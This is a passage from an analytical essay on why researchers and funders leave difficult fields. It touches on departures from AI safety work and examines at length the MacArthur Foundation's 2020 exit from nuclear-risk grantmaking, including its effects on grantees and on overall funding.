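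Other people doubt whether their work would help. One commenter on an effective altruism forum stayed out of AI because they felt clueless about which actions would help and suspected that the movement's involvement had already made the danger worse. Another commenter in the same discussion had spent months thinking about leaving for the same reason, but stayed because they thought a small number of people would determine the course of AI anyway, and that those people would on average care less about humanity. They added that even a 1% chance of identifying a few reliable strategies would justify research into what works.

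This problem is more serious than a low chance of success. Large stakes can make up for a tiny chance of helping, but not for an equal chance of doing equal harm. The second commenter's first reason doesn't solve the problem, because a well-meaning person who can't tell which actions help may do no better than the people she would replace. The second reason is stronger, since research into which strategies work could reduce the uncertainty.

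### Departures that nobody announces

Leike, Sharma, Coxon and Garriga-Alonso didn't say they were leaving because catastrophe was too likely to be worth fighting, but that is only weak evidence that this reason is rare. Writing a public letter takes effort and may annoy future employers, so it is most worthwhile for someone who believes public pressure can still change the outcome. A researcher who has lost hope has less reason to write one, and may take another job without her colleagues ever learning why.

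Researchers who do explain why they left choose which reason to give. Someone who is worn out, expects her project to fail and has a better-paid offer might truthfully say that it was time for a change. In a discussion of alignment work, one participant estimated that they could earn ten times as much in a job making AI more capable. A discouraged researcher who accepted such an offer might not know herself how much the low odds of success had influenced her.

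Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He did still own shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares suggests that his worry was sincere, but it can't show whether he was worried mainly about the odds, the race or his own part in it.

### The MacArthur Foundation's "line of sight"

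A foundation's decision can be better documented, because evaluators may have assessed the chance of success beforehand. The MacArthur Foundation had supported work on nuclear risk for about 40 years. In 2015 it made that work one of its "Big Bets", time-limited programmes with ambitious goals. It aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, and to eliminate existing stockpiles. It hoped for a stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on these materials by 2030.

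Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Challenges*, evaluated the programme for the foundation. By June 2020 the programme had made 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organisations. The evaluators looked for a "line of sight" to its goals, meaning progress so far that indicated a clear likelihood of reaching them. They found no clear line of sight to the 2025 goal unless world events became more favourable and MacArthur changed its strategy, and none to the 2030 goal. They did not estimate the probability of reaching either goal.

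The grantees had achieved smaller things. They helped close a plutonium facility in South Carolina and helped secure research funding for submarine fuel that can't be used in weapons. They also kept governments talking to each other. But the United States had withdrawn from several agreements, including the Iran nuclear deal, and the evaluators considered the whole system much weaker than when the programme began. They described many of the gains as "palliative" because these gains slowed a decline without reversing it.

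The MacArthur Foundation decided to leave the field at the end of 2020. It later explained that it could not see the programme reaching its goals in the time allowed. It announced the decision in February 2021 and spent about $30 million more on a closing programme, which ended in 2024.

Of the cases here, this comes closest to leaving because success is unlikely, though the low odds were probably not the only reason. Someone at a grantee organisation pointed out that MacArthur had a new president who was reviewing its priorities, and that its lead nuclear programme officer had left at about the same time, leaving nobody to argue for the work. The foundation also says the evaluation was one of several things it considered. It had always intended its Big Bets to end. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* quotes the argument that a funder has to end programmes to change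 with the times and support different groups.

### Objections from the nuclear field

Grantees mostly accepted that the 2030 goal was out of reach but objected to the conclusion MacArthur drew. In the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the group's director was puzzled that the board had not simply changed the goal and moved the money to nuclear work with better prospects. In the terms used for researchers, MacArthur had a good reason to switch approach but chose to exit.

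The evaluation supports this objection. Gienapp and colleagues couldn't tell whether progress seemed slow because of the political situation, because their data were too limited to reveal it, or because MacArthur's plan had gaps it could have fixed. They also listed opportunities, such as strengthening the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and helping Japan dispose of its plutonium. The MacArthur Foundation warns that applying the findings to the wider nuclear field "is a misuse of this report".

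Michael Krepon, an arms control expert whose work MacArthur had funded, objected to the goal itself. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he argued that success in this field consists largely of things that don't happen, and that big problems need constant management because they are hard to eradicate. By that standard, every annual bet MacArthur had placed on preventing nuclear war had succeeded. He noted that the foundation was moving on to homelessness, another problem that will persist.

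Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly risk of nuclear war would have risen from 1% to 2% without the grantees, but rose to only 1.9% with them. Anyone judging the programme by its 2030 goal would see rising risk and no treaty. Yet the grants would have cut the yearly risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which could easily be worth $15 million. The evaluators mostly assessed whether MacArthur would reach its goal, but the decision to stay or leave depends on what the next grant would achieve.

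Krepon's standard has the opposite fault, because a funder that counts every year without a nuclear war as a success could never discover that its arms control grants were achieving nothing. MacArthur would have needed an estimate of how much more dangerous the world would be without its grantees, and neither side offered one.

### What happened to the grantees

Estimates of MacArthur's share of the field's philanthropic funding range from about 30% to 45%. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, puts it at about $15 million of $47 million a year. Toma expected a net loss of only about $5 million a year, because another funder, Longview Philanthropy, planned to start giving around $10 million. Todd (2024), in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, says the withdrawal reduced the total from $50 million to $30 million.

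Some organisations depended on MacArthur for a large part of their income. The Arms Control Association, with 11.5 full-time staff, received $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from the foundation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lost a grant that provided $335,000 a year of its roughly $1.2 million budget, according to Tierney (2021) in *‘A big blow’*.

Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", and Todd wrote that people with decades of experience would be unable to find jobs. The best evidence of what followed comes from the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), based on interviews with 68 people. Nearly half of the ten core organisations it covers had found some replacement funding. Most were anxious but hopeful, while a couple thought they or the field were in crisis. A few grantees had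 noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. These are impressions from a few organisations, and nobody appears to have counted how many researchers left or tracked where they went.

Anyone who did lose a job this way left because a funder thought one strategy was unlikely to succeed, regardless of their own view of the odds. MIRI's former theorists were in much the same position. One pessimistic judgement by a large funder can therefore push more people out of a field than many individual decisions to quit, and the first to go may be newcomers who had only just decided the work was worth doing.

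The withdrawal also made the remaining work more neglected. If returns are logarithmic and Todd's figures are right, an extra dollar now achieves about two thirds more than before. Toma likewise argued that new donors could have an unusually large influence. A commenter in a discussion of the funding gap was more cautious, arguing that MacArthur's departure is some evidence that nuclear work isn't cost-effective, at least for people who trust the foundation's judgement. But the evaluation covered a single strategy and the foundation was changing direction anyway, so its departure should only slightly lower a new donor's estimate of the rest of the field.
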